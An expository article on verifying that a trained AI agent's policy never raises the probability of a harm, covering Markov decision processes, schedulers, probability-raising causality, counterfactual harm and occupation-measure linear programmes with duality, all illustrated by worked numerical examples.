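# Searching for worst-case schedulers with occupation-measure linear programmes to verify that an AI agent's policy never raises the probability of a harm

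## What is being verified, and who chooses what?

Probabilistic model checking is a way to prove properties of systems that involve chance. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise property, for instance that an airbag fails with at most some tiny probability, and a program calculates whether the model has that property. The calculation covers every possible run, whereas testing samples only some of them. The field goes back to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to check randomised algorithms running on several computers at once. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its spread to communication protocols, security and pacemakers, and more recently to robots and other autonomous systems.

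The policy being verified is the rule an AI agent uses to choose actions. The agent learns it through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the usual way to check a policy, in which a solver takes the trained policy and a safety property and returns either a guarantee or a counterexample. Some solvers map out the unsafe regions instead. Checking the policy one decision at a time isn't enough, because the agent's actions determine which situations it meets later. A policy can look robust at every step and still go wrong over a long run as small errors compound.

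The property to be verified is that the agent's behaviour never makes a particular harm more likely. This is a comparison between probabilities, and it has no definite meaning until we specify which choices the agent makes and which are left to everything else.

### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, a finite set of actions, and a table of transition probabilities. The entry P(s, a, t) is the probability of landing in state t after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the system reached that state. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that every transition has two steps. The first is a choice among the actions available in the current state, and the model assigns no probability to that choice.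 Then the next state is drawn at random, using the probabilities for the chosen action.

Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example small enough to work by hand. At the start there are two actions, A and B. Action A leads to harm with certainty. Action B leads to a state c with probability 1/2 and otherwise to safety. From c there is nothing to choose, and harm follows with probability 1/2, safety with probability 1/2. Harm and safety are terminal states, meaning that they have no actions and the run stops there. (Baier and colleagues draw the harm as two states, one for harm that comes directly from A and one for harm that comes through c, which keeps the two routes apart.)

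A path records one run as a sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. For example, "Start, B, c, harm" is a path, with the one forced action at c left out. Once B is chosen, the path's probability is the product of the probabilities along the way, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The reachability probability of a set of states is the total probability of all paths that enter the set. Most safety questions are about the reachability probability of the harm states.

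The conditional probability of harm given c is the probability that a run visits c and ends in harm, divided by the probability that it visits c at all:

Pr(harm | c) = Pr(c and harm) / Pr(c)

It is undefined when c cannot be reached, because that would mean dividing by zero. This matters a good deal in what follows.

### Schedulers

These probabilities are undefined until something settles the choice between A and B. In the theory, a scheduler does this. It is a rule that takes the history of the run so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available now. Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with random transitions and no choices left to make, so every event of interest has a definite probability.

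Schedulers differ in whether they use memory and whether they choose at random. A memoryless scheduler looks only at the current state, while a scheduler with memory can use the whole history, for example by acting differently on a second visit to a state. A deterministic scheduler always settles on one action, while a randomised scheduler may choose between actions at random. The example has two deterministic schedulers, "always A" and "always B", and infinitely many randomised ones. One randomised scheduler takes A or B with probability 1/2 each. Harm is certain under A and has probability 1/4 under B, so the probability of harm under this scheduler is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

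| Scheduler | Probability of reaching c | Probability of harm | Probability of harm, given c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A or B, evenly | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/2 |

For many properties the coin-tossing and the memory are unnecessary. If the task is to find the highest or lowest probability of reaching a target, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, note that memoryless deterministic schedulers suffice. Comparisons are different, and this is why Baier and colleagues built the example. Suppose someone suspects that passing through c makes harm more likely. Under "always B" the suspicion looks right, since harm has probability 1/2 after c and only 1/4 overall. "Always A" never reaches c, so it has no bearing on the matter. Anyone who checked only the deterministic schedulers would therefore conclude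 that c raises the probability of harm in every case. The even mix refutes this: harm after c still has probability 1/2, but harm overall now has probability 5/8. In fact any scheduler that reaches c and gives A more than a one-third share will do. (Which comparison deserves the name "raising the probability of harm" is a question of its own.)

Memory can also be necessary. In a second example from Baier and colleagues, the run reaches a state s with probability 1/2. One action at s leads to harm or to a suspect state with equal probability, and the suspect state always returns directly to s. The other action at s leads to harm with probability 1/4. Every memoryless scheduler that reaches the suspect state makes harm more likely after it than overall. A scheduler that takes the first action on the first visit to s and the second action on the next visit makes harm less likely after the suspect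 state (1/4) than overall (5/16).

Such cases also arise in natural problems. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) study John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, which tosses the coin twice, keeps the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. They let the bias change from toss to toss anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61, and the scheduler picks each bias. Without randomisation, the scheduler could use only the two endpoints of that range, and with bounded memory, its sequence of biases would eventually repeat, so representing the problem properly requires schedulers with both randomisation and unbounded memory. Across all such schedulers, the probabilities of the two outcomes can differ, but by no more than 0.05.

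### The agent's policy is not the scheduler

When the system under test is an AI agent, "policy" and "scheduler" need separate meanings. Forejt and colleagues point out that both words, along with "adversary" and "strategy", name the same mathematical object. This is formally correct, since a trained policy is also a rule for picking actions. Here, the policy is the agent's own learned rule, which no longer changes after training, and the aim is to find out what it does. The scheduler stands for whatever is still open: what users ask for, what other agents do, what an attacker tries, and causes that nobody has managed to put into the model with a probability attached.

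If the agent makes all the choices, none are left for a scheduler. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC handles this case. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC queries the policy for an action in each reachable state and adds only the states that action can lead to. The result is a Markov chain, which gives a single probability.

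In the running example, the choice between A and B could be the agent's or a user's. If it is the agent's and its policy always picks B, the probability of harm is 1/4 and the analysis is finished. If it is a user's, the agent's policy doesn't settle it, so both actions stay in the model and the probability of harm can be anything from 1/4 to 1. The diagram and its numbers are the same in both cases, so whoever builds the model has to decide which choices to fix and which to leave open, and no algorithm will catch a mistake in that decision.

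Realistic models contain both sorts of choice. Baier and colleagues mention systems whose states are divided into groups, each controlled by a different agent. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) treats such a system as a game between a controller and its environment, and looks for a controller strategy that guarantees the property whatever the environment does. When a trained agent is verified, the controller's strategy is already fixed and only the environment's choices remain open.

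The same MDP can therefore be used for two purposes, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues call synthesis and verification. Synthesis means finding one scheduler that achieves a property, as a designer would, while verification means checking that the property holds under every scheduler. In the running example, synthesis succeeds for the property "harm has probability at most 0.3" because a scheduler can choose B, but verification fails because a scheduler can also choose A.

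### Why the worst case

A system fails verification if even one way of settling its open choices leads to a bad result. Averaging over those choices would require weights, and the choices are open because nobody has defensible weights for them. The lecture slides of PRISM's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), a course built around one of the main software tools in the field, list the standard cases: the order in which parallel components act, an unknown adversary, and unknown model parameters. An attacker in particular has no fixed habits to average over and will look for the bad case.

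Some tools do average, without drawing attention to it. *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2020) points out that several simulation-based checkers accept models with open choices and then settle each choice at random. The result is only guaranteed to lie between the true minimum and the true maximum. In the running example, such a tool could report 5/8, which is neither an upper bound (the maximum is 1) nor a lower bound (the minimum is 1/4).

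A result that holds for every scheduler needs no guess about the environment, and it covers whatever environment the agent meets, provided the model can represent it. But it can be too pessimistic. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the code-breaking game Mastermind. A scheduler in an ordinary MDP can base its choices on everything in the state, including the secret code, so it wins trivially. A real adversary who can't see the secret is weaker, so the analysis can raise an alarm over an attack that nobody could carry out. In a safety check, a false alarm is a better error than a missed harm, but too many would make the method useless in practice. Modellers who know something about the environment can narrow the range of schedulers. Baier and colleagues do this by combining the MDP with a small automaton that enforces a rule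 on the sequence of actions, such as "alternate between these two".

With a comparison, the "worst" scheduler also no longer means the most harmful one. In the running example, the most harmful scheduler is "always A", which never reaches c and so gives no information about it. The schedulers that disprove the claim about c are mixtures, so a search for the maximum probability of harm won't find them.

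### Runs that never end

The running example stops after at most two steps, but many models can run forever because they contain end components. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) defines an end component as a set of states together with some of their actions, such that no chosen action can lead outside the set and every state in the set can be reached from every other. For example, a robot may be able to wander between all the rooms in one wing of a building. Even if the wing has a door to the street, the robot stays inside forever if the scheduler never picks the action "go through the door". A loop is not always an end component. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that attempts a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to try again. This loop is not an end component, because no scheduler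 can remove the 0.3 chance of leaving it on each attempt, and a system that keeps trying will finish with probability 1. Some authors give each finished state an action that leads back to the same state, which makes it a tiny end component, while Baier and colleagues give finished states no actions, so they don't count. End components cause trouble for any method that counts visits, since a run that stays in one forever can visit the same state infinitely often.

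The model of an agent that works indefinitely is likely to have end components, and nobody has fully modelled the environment of an agent in the open world. Can a search over every scheduler still prove that such an agent's learned policy never makes a given harm more likely?

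## What does it mean to never raise the probability of a harm?

A claim that something raises the probability of harm needs a baseline. The baseline could be the overall probability of harm in the same system, the probability under a different policy, or the probability after a different action. A simpler requirement, which needs no baseline, is that the probability of harm stay below a fixed limit. All four properties can be defined in an MDP, and a system can satisfy one while violating another.

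### Four properties

The threshold property sets a limit λ in advance and requires, under every scheduler, that

Pr(harm) ≤ λ

If the choice between A and B in the running example is left open, this holds only for λ = 1, because "always A" makes harm certain. A threshold also does not account for where the harm comes from, so a hospital that treats very sick people will fail a tight limit however good its doctors are.

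The candidate-set property compares two probabilities under the same scheduler. Let C be the candidate set, the states whose visits someone suspects of making harm more likely. Baier and colleagues define two versions. The global version treats C as a unit:

Pr(harm | the run reaches C) > Pr(harm)

The strict version looks at each member c separately, and conditions on c being the first member of C that the run reaches:

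Pr(harm | the run reaches c before any other member of C) > Pr(harm), for every c in C

A small Markov chain from the same paper shows the difference. One third of runs go to a state c1, where harm is certain. Another third go to c2, where harm has probability 1/4. The remaining third avoid both states and add 1/12 to the total, so harm has probability 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2 overall. Among runs that reach the set {c1, c2}, harm has probability (1/3 + 1/12) / (2/3) = 5/8. The set therefore raises the probability of harm, although c2 alone lowers it (1/4 compared with 1/2). If every member raises the probability, the set must too, because the probability for the set is a weighted average of the probabilities for its members.

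The strict version suits an engineer who wants a list of states to avoid. Baier and colleagues recommend the global version when a monitor can't tell the members of C apart, or when C contains the states that one agent controls and the engineer wants to know whether that agent's decisions matter.

For a safety claim, though, the global version can miss a dangerous state if the set also contains a harmless one. Suppose we change the chain so that harm never follows c2 but does follow half of the runs that avoid both states. Harm still has probability 1/2 overall, and it now also has probability 1/2 after a visit to the set, so the set doesn't raise the probability of harm. But harm is still certain after c1. To show that no visit makes harm more likely, one should therefore check each state separately.

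The default comparison puts the agent's policy and a default policy, such as doing nothing, into the same environment. The policy passes if, under every scheduler for the environment's choices,

Pr_policy(harm) ≤ Pr_default(harm)

Suppose the choice in the running example belongs to the agent, its policy picks B, and the default is A. The policy cuts the probability of harm from 1 to 1/4, so it passes easily. Yet under the same policy, visiting c raises the probability of harm from 1/4 to 1/2. The candidate-set property identifies states where a visit indicates that harm is more likely in that run, and a good policy can pass through such states.

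The action comparison is about a single decision. It asks whether taking an action in a state makes harm more likely than never taking that action there:

Pr(harm from s, taking the action) > Pr(harm from s, never taking it)

In the running example, A raises the probability of harm to 1, compared with 1/4 under B. Baier and colleagues show that if the run can't return to s, the question of whether A raises the probability compared with B can be turned into a candidate-set question by changing the model.

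### Always, not always, and never

Baier and colleagues call C a probability-raising cause if it raises the probability of harm under every scheduler that reaches it. That is a sensible definition for explaining a system, since the explanation then holds however the open choices turn out. But the absence of such a cause is a very weak fact. It means only that there is some scheduler that reaches C without making harm more likely. Safety needs a different statement:

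- C always raises harm if Pr(harm | C) > Pr(harm) under every scheduler that reaches C.
- C never raises harm if Pr(harm | C) ≤ Pr(harm) under every scheduler that reaches C.

In the running example c does neither, since it raises the probability of harm when A's share is below 1/3 and lowers it when the share is above 1/3. A tool that reports "c is not a probability-raising cause" is correct, but it would be a serious mistake to take this to mean that c is safe, because under "always B" harm is twice as likely after c as it is overall.

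Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Quality Measures for Predictors in Markov Decision Processes*, define a "probability-raising policy", which is better suited to a safety check. It is a single scheduler that reaches C and under which C raises the probability of the bad outcome. (They use "policy" for any scheduler.) C never raises the probability of the bad outcome exactly when no such scheduler exists, and any such scheduler is a witness scheduler for the violation.

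"Never raises" is a strict condition. Suppose harm follows c with probability p > 0, and some scheduler reaches c on a fraction q < 1 of runs and keeps all other runs free of harm. The overall probability of harm is then pq, which is less than p, so c raises it. Almost any state from which harm is possible will fail the condition if the scheduler has a safe alternative.

A system can also pass for bad reasons. The start state can't raise the probability of harm, even if harm is certain from there, because every run passes through it and the two sides of the comparison are equal. If harm is equally likely from every state, no state raises it. So a system can satisfy "never raises" for every candidate set while causing harm 99% of the time. It therefore makes sense to check a threshold or a default comparison as well.

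### Raising a probability without causing the harm

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers tried to define causes as events that raise the probabilities of their effects. The counterexamples they found also apply to a careless safety check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes a standard one, in which a drop in atmospheric pressure makes the mercury in a barometer fall and also brings on a storm. Suppose, for illustration, that pressure drops on half of all days, that a storm follows 80% of the drops whatever the barometer does, and that neither a storm nor a falling barometer occurs otherwise. A storm then has probability 0.4 overall and 0.8 after the barometer falls, even though pushing the mercury down would not make a storm more likely.

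The fallen barometer would still count as a cause under the candidate-set property, which requires only that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more probable. Similarly, if an AI agent sends a warning whenever it detects danger, harm is more common after warnings, so the states in which the agent has just sent one would count as causes of harm.

Hans Reichenbach replied that the common cause "screens off" the barometer from the storm. Once we know that the pressure has dropped, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the barometer reads. Nancy Cartwright later built this into the definition by requiring a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context, where a context fixes the other causes of the effect. The action comparison already does something similar, because it compares two actions in the same state and so holds fixed everything the state records.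 It can't hold fixed causes that are missing from the model, so if the modeller left out the pressure and estimated the probabilities from past records, the false alarm would come back.

Common causes can also hide a real effect. In the encyclopedia's example, smokers mostly live in the countryside, where the air is clean, so they get less lung cancer overall than non-smokers even though smoking causes it. The even mix of A and B in the running example has this structure. The scheduler's coin toss decides both whether the run can reach c and whether harm is certain. Among the runs that take B, visiting c makes harm more likely, and it only looks protective when we pool those runs with the ones that took A. The mixed scheduler therefore refutes the probabilistic claim, which is the one that Baier and colleagues define, but arguably not the causal claim about c.

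Pre-emption is a different problem. Suzy and Billy are aiming rocks at a bottle. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, and he departs from this plan 10% of the time. His throws hit with probability 0.9 and hers with probability 0.5. If Suzy throws, the bottle breaks with probability 0.545, and if she holds back, with probability 0.81. Her throw therefore makes breakage less likely, but if her rock smashes the bottle, she has plainly caused it to break. In a second version, they throw at the same time. Billy's throw raises the probability of breakage from 0.5 to 0.95, but his rock misses and hers hits, so his throw didn't cause the bottle to break.

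David Lewis handled the first version with a chain of intermediate events. Once Billy has held back, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's rock being in the air, and the rock is in the air because she threw it. Lewis accepted that this does not deal with every kind of pre-emption. Luke Fenton-Glynn instead holds fixed what actually happened elsewhere. Given that Billy didn't throw, Suzy's throw raises the probability of breakage from 0.01 (the chance of an unrelated accident) to 0.5. In the second version he also takes into account that Billy's rock missed, and a throw that misses doesn't make breakage more likely.

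Fenton-Glynn's test can run on a computer. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, express it as a logical formula about a Markov chain without cycles. In their introductory example, a car has to climb out of a valley, and they identify the cause of failure as an early state in which the car is moving slowly and accelerating forwards. The car passes through this state and then fails with probability 0.345, and it fails without passing through the state with probability 0.15. The example barely tests the method, because it contains no circumstances to hold fixed. The plain probability-raising condition gives the same answer, since half of all runs reach the state, which makes the probability of failure 0.69 after it and 0.495 overall.

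These puzzles matter less before deployment than they do in court. Billy's throw missed, but it was a real risk, so a safety check should flag it. Suzy's throw is harder to judge, because it made breakage less likely and a check on probabilities would pass it, yet she still broke the bottle. The probability of harm doesn't settle the moral question of whether an agent may cause a harm itself because something else would probably have caused it anyway.

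### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some recent definitions of harm address this by comparing outcomes for the same person. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have survived without it.

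Their measure of harm is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken)

where both utilities belong to the same patient in the same circumstances. The maximum stops gains for some patients from cancelling losses for others. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the harm is the probability that a patient dies and would otherwise have lived. This is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Treatment 2.

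The default comparison rates the two treatments equally, since each cuts the probability of death from 0.5 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which here is 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2. A policy that causes no counterfactual harm therefore passes the default comparison, but so does a policy that harms many people but saves at least as many others. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs of actions, defining the "harm rate" as the share of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average.

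This measure still misses some pre-emption cases. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. There are two camps close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and the drone can't tell which is which. It bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so the probability of their deaths didn't rise, and the formula above gives a harm of zero. Most people would still say that the drone harmed them. (Richens and colleagues offer a more elaborate, path-dependent measure for complicated cases.)

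Beckers and colleagues define an event as harming someone if it causes them an outcome worse than a default level of utility. Their test for causation allows some actual facts to be held fixed. If we hold fixed that the rebels' attack never took place, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them, so the bombing caused their deaths. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), uses the same kind of causal test to measure how much harm an event does. Richens and colleagues object that this approach sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable except in simple models.

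Both approaches need a default, and people disagree about what it should be. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a patient who dies because a diagnostic system missed a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the outcome with that of a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that the fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under the policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition locates the disagreement in the choice of default. A proof that a policy does no more harm than the default is therefore useful only to the extent that the default is well chosen.

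A more basic obstacle for verification is that an MDP doesn't contain enough information to determine counterfactual harm. Its transition table gives the probability of each outcome after each action, but not what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. If we know only that 50% of patients die untreated and 20% die treated, the counterfactual harm could be anywhere from 0, if everyone who dies under treatment would have died anyway, to 0.2, if all of them would have lived without it.

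*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates bounds of this kind for MDPs in general. Given one observed transition, it finds the range of probabilities for what would have happened from another state or after another action, over all causal models that fit the MDP. The range can be so wide that it is useless. In one example, two counterfactual probabilities could each be anything from 0 to 1, while the Gumbel-max model, a popular causal model, gives exactly 0.35 and 0.65.

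Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. Roughly, the first is that the outcome would have changed only to one that the alternative made relatively more likely. The second is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world, and failing to see a possible outcome can't make it more likely. In the example, these assumptions fix the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6. Both seem reasonable, but a certificate based on them would depend on claims that outcome data can't confirm, since nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. The four properties need only the transition probabilities, but they treat Treatments 1 and 2 as equally safe.

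### Is "every scheduler" too strict?

John Dupré raised an objection to Cartwright's requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every background context, and the objection applies to schedulers too. He imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. On Cartwright's definition, discovering this gene would mean that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, which seems absurd. Dupré proposed averaging over contexts, weighting each by how common it is. Ellery Eells preferred to call smoking a "mixed cause" in such a population, a term that also fits c in the running example.

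Baier and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is strong and that often no set satisfies it. A single scheduler that reaches C and makes harm certain overall refutes the claim that C always raises the probability of harm. They therefore restrict the schedulers with an automaton. This is useful at design time, for studying one scenario at a time, and after an accident, when log files show which actions the system took.

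An automaton can forbid A in the running example, and c then always raises the probability of harm. It can't enforce a rule like "A happens at most a quarter of the time", because it accepts or rejects individual runs, and no individual run violates a limit on a probability. The modeller can get the same effect by replacing A with an action that behaves like A with probability 1/4 and like B otherwise. Under every scheduler, A's behaviour then occurs with probability at most 1/4, the overall probability of harm is at most 7/16, and c always raises that probability.

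Restrictions like these also make "never raises" easier to prove, because fewer schedulers could violate it. A safety proof therefore depends on the restriction holding in the real environment. If users choose A more often than the model allows, the proof doesn't cover them.

Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues average over all memoryless schedulers, giving equal weight to equal regions of the space of action probabilities. Their "causal volume" is the fraction of this space in which C raises the probability of the bad outcome. In the running example it is 1/3, because c raises the probability of harm when A's share is below 1/3.

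In one of the paper's examples, a network sends a message through relay X with probability 2/3 and relay Y with probability 1/3. Depending on the scheduler, the chance of losing the message is between 1/4 and 1/2 at X and between 1/2 and 1 at Y. Passing through Y raises the probability of loss except under the one scheduler that makes both chances exactly 1/2. The causal volume of Y is therefore 1, even though Y doesn't always raise the probability of loss. The average also leaves out schedulers with memory, so the causal volume is 1 in the earlier example too, where only a scheduler with memory could refute the claim about the suspect state.

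Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues argue that a volume of exactly zero would rule out every memoryless violation, because if C raises the probability under one memoryless scheduler, it also does so under a whole region of similar ones. Exact volumes are hard to compute, so the paper suggests estimating them by random sampling, but a sample will usually miss a very small dangerous region.

The weights are also a problem. Dupré's came from a real population, whereas a uniform weighting of schedulers isn't based on how users or attackers behave, and it even depends on how the modeller labels the actions. If we split A into two identical actions, A1 and A2, the system behaves as before, but the causal volume of c falls from 1/3 to 1/9, because a scheduler drawn at random now tends to give the two copies of A a larger combined probability. The paper mainly uses such averages to rank predictors,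 which is reasonable. For example, Y gets a better average score than X as a predictor of lost messages. But to show that a policy never raises the probability of a harm, the search has to cover every scheduler that the environment might produce.

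## How does a linear programme search every scheduler at once?

An MDP with 50 states and two actions in each has 2^50 memoryless deterministic schedulers, roughly a million billion, and allowing randomisation and memory makes the number infinite. We can't try them all, but we can describe each scheduler by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. These averages satisfy linear equations, so standard software can search all the schedulers together by solving a linear programme, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear equations and inequalities. The 50-state model needs only 100 variables and 50 equations.

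### The frequency equations

Let x(s, a) be the expected frequency of action a in state s, meaning the average number of times a run takes a in s. Together, these numbers are called the occupation measure. A run can return to s, so x(s, a) can exceed 1 and isn't a probability. Summing x(s, a) over the actions available in s gives x(s), the expected number of visits to s.

No action can happen a negative number of times, so

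x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Every run begins with one visit to the start state. All other visits come from transitions. If a run takes action b in state t x(t, b) times on average, and each time lands in s with probability P(t, b, s), this adds x(t, b) · P(t, b, s) expected visits to s. Summing over all t and b gives the frequency equations:

x(start) = 1 + Σ x(t, b) · P(t, b, start)

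x(s) = Σ x(t, b) · P(t, b, s) for every other non-terminal state s

It may help to picture water. One unit flows in at the start, the scheduler decides how to divide the flow at each state, and the water drains away at the terminal states. A run can enter a terminal state only once, so the expected number of arrivals there is simply the probability of ending there. In particular,

Pr(harm) = Σ x(t, b) · P(t, b, harm)

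which is a weighted sum of the variables and therefore something a linear programme can maximise.

The running example has three variables: x_A and x_B for the two actions at the start, and x_c for the forced action at c. The equations are

x_A + x_B = 1

x_c = ½ x_B

and the probability of harm is x_A + ½ x_c. Substituting the equations into this gives

Pr(harm) = 1/4 + 3/4 x_A

where x_A can be anything from 0 to 1. The maximum is 1, at x_A = 1, x_B = 0, x_c = 0. The minimum is 1/4, at x_A = 0, x_B = 1, x_c = 1/2. Every value in between is also a solution, and x_A = 1/2 gives the 5/8 of the even mix.

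### Why the solutions are exactly the schedulers

In an MDP without end components, non-negative numbers x(s, a) satisfy the frequency equations if and only if they are the expected frequencies of some scheduler. In that case, some memoryless randomised scheduler also has those frequencies. This is Theorem 9.16 in Lodewijk Kallenberg's lecture notes on MDPs, in the form Baier and colleagues use. Verification needs both directions, because every scheduler must satisfy the equations and every solution must match a scheduler.

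Every scheduler gives a solution, even one with unlimited memory, because the counting of arrivals above assumed nothing about how the scheduler chooses. The counting needs only that the expected numbers are finite. They are finite when there are no end components, because the expected number of steps before a run stops is then finite.

For the converse we have to build a scheduler from a solution, and division does it. In state s, choose action a with probability

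x(s, a) / x(s)

If x(s) = 0, the run never gets to s and any choice will do. To check that this scheduler has the right frequencies, note that fixing it turns the model into a Markov chain. The expected visits in that chain satisfy a system with one linear equation for each unknown, and the system has exactly one solution because the chain can't run forever. The totals x(s) satisfy it, so they must be the expected visits. (An end component breaks this step, since flow can circulate in a loop that it never entered.)

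In the running example, the solution with the most harm has x_A = 1 and x_B = 0, so the recovered scheduler is "always A". The solution with the least harm gives "always B". The division changes nothing here because every run visits the start exactly once.

In the earlier example with memory, half of all runs reach s. The first action there, here called "loop", leads back to s through the suspect state c half the time. The second is called "exit". The scheduler that loops on its first visit and exits on its second takes "loop" an average of 1/2 times per run and "exit" 1/4 times, for an average of 3/4 visits to s. Dividing the average number of loops by the average number of visits gives a memoryless scheduler that loops with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 on every visit.

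A scheduler that tosses a fair coin before the run and then always loops or always exits also has the same frequencies. Baier and colleagues mix schedulers in general this way, averaging the frequencies and then dividing to get the action probabilities. Averaging the action probabilities directly would give a scheduler that loops half the time, which is wrong because runs that loop return to s more often and should count for more.

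| Scheduler | Expected visits to c | Probability of reaching c | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop once, then exit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Loop with probability 2/3 on every visit | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/16 |
| Toss a coin, then always loop or always exit | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 |

The three schedulers have the same expected number of visits to c and the same probability of harm, but they differ in their probability of ever reaching c. The theorem still holds in that example, where only a scheduler with memory could refute the claim about c, because it guarantees only that some memoryless scheduler has the same expected counts. An expected count equals a probability only for states that no run visits twice, so Baier and colleagues alter the model before writing any equations, to ensure that no run returns to a candidate state.

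### What else the equations can express

The solutions form a region with flat sides, like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. A weighted sum of the variables always reaches its maximum at a corner of this region, and the corners correspond to memoryless deterministic schedulers. That is why such schedulers are enough when the question is about the highest or lowest probability of harm. In the running example the region is a line segment, with "always A" at one end and "always B" at the other. The schedulers that refute the claim about c lie strictly between the ends, so a search of the corners misses them. (Expressing that refutation takes a product of two frequencies, so a linear programme alone can't find it.)

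Any extra requirement that is linear in the frequencies just adds a row. To look for a scheduler that makes harm at least 0.4 likely, we add

x_A + ½ x_c ≥ 0.4

The remaining solutions have x_A ≥ 1/5, and each is a witness scheduler, for instance the one that takes A on one run in five. If we had required harm of at least 1.1, no solution would remain.

A linear programme can include several rows at once. Suppose a designer wants a scheduler that takes A on at least half of all runs, because A is quick, and still keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.7. Only schedulers that take A with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 satisfy both rows, and all of them are randomised. This is multi-objective model checking, which became an established use of linear programming in verification in the 2000s. Gerlach and colleagues generalise it to compare the probabilities of different events. For von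 Neumann's coin, they score a run 1 if it ends in one result and −1 if it ends in the other, then find the lowest and highest expected score over all schedulers. The expected score is the difference between the two probabilities, so this comparison stays linear.

The method is much older than model checking. Alan Manne published a linear programme for sequential decisions in 1960, with inventory control as his example. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits the approach to d'Epenoux (1963) and Derman (1970), and Kallenberg later extended the theory. They were all looking for the scheduler that runs a process most cheaply, and verification uses the same equations to look for a bad scheduler.

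### Proving that no scheduler does worse

Anyone can check a witness scheduler by fixing it and calculating the probability of harm. A claim that no witness exists is harder to check because it covers infinitely many schedulers. But every linear programme has a related programme, called its dual, whose solution is a short proof of the claim.

The running example is a poor illustration because its maximum is 1, so we use the earlier restricted version, in which a mixed action, here called A′, replaces A. A′ leads to harm with probability 1/4, to c with probability 3/8 and to safety with probability 3/8. B is still available.

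Now give each state s a number u(s), a ceiling on the probability of harm from there. Harm itself gets 1 and safety gets 0. The ceilings are valid if no action leads, on average, to a higher ceiling than the one it started from:

Σ P(s, a, t) · u(t) ≤ u(s) for every state s and action a

where the sum runs over the possible next states t. With u(start) = 7/16 and u(c) = 1/2, there are three inequalities to check:

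- A′ at the start: 1/4 · 1 + 3/8 · 1/2 + 3/8 · 0 = 7/16, which is allowed.
- B at the start: 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4, which is below 7/16.
- The forced action at c: 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2, which is allowed.

This proves that harm has probability at most 7/16 under every scheduler. As a run proceeds, the ceiling of its current state can't rise on average, whatever the scheduler does and however much memory it uses. The ceiling starts at 7/16 and is 1 in every run that ends in harm, so if more than 7/16 of runs ended in harm, the average ceiling would have risen.

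We can get the same result from the frequency equations. For this model they are

x_A′ + x_B = 1

x_c = 3/8 x_A′ + 1/2 x_B

Multiply the equation for the start by its ceiling, 7/16, and the equation for c by its ceiling, 1/2. Adding them and rearranging gives

Pr(harm) = 7/16 − 3/16 x_B

Since x_B can't be negative, the probability of harm can't exceed 7/16. The ceilings are the multipliers that make the frequencies cancel. The dual programme finds the lowest valid u(start), with one variable for each state and one inequality for each action in each state. Linear-programming duality guarantees that this lowest ceiling equals the highest probability of harm, so a proof of this form can always establish the exact maximum.

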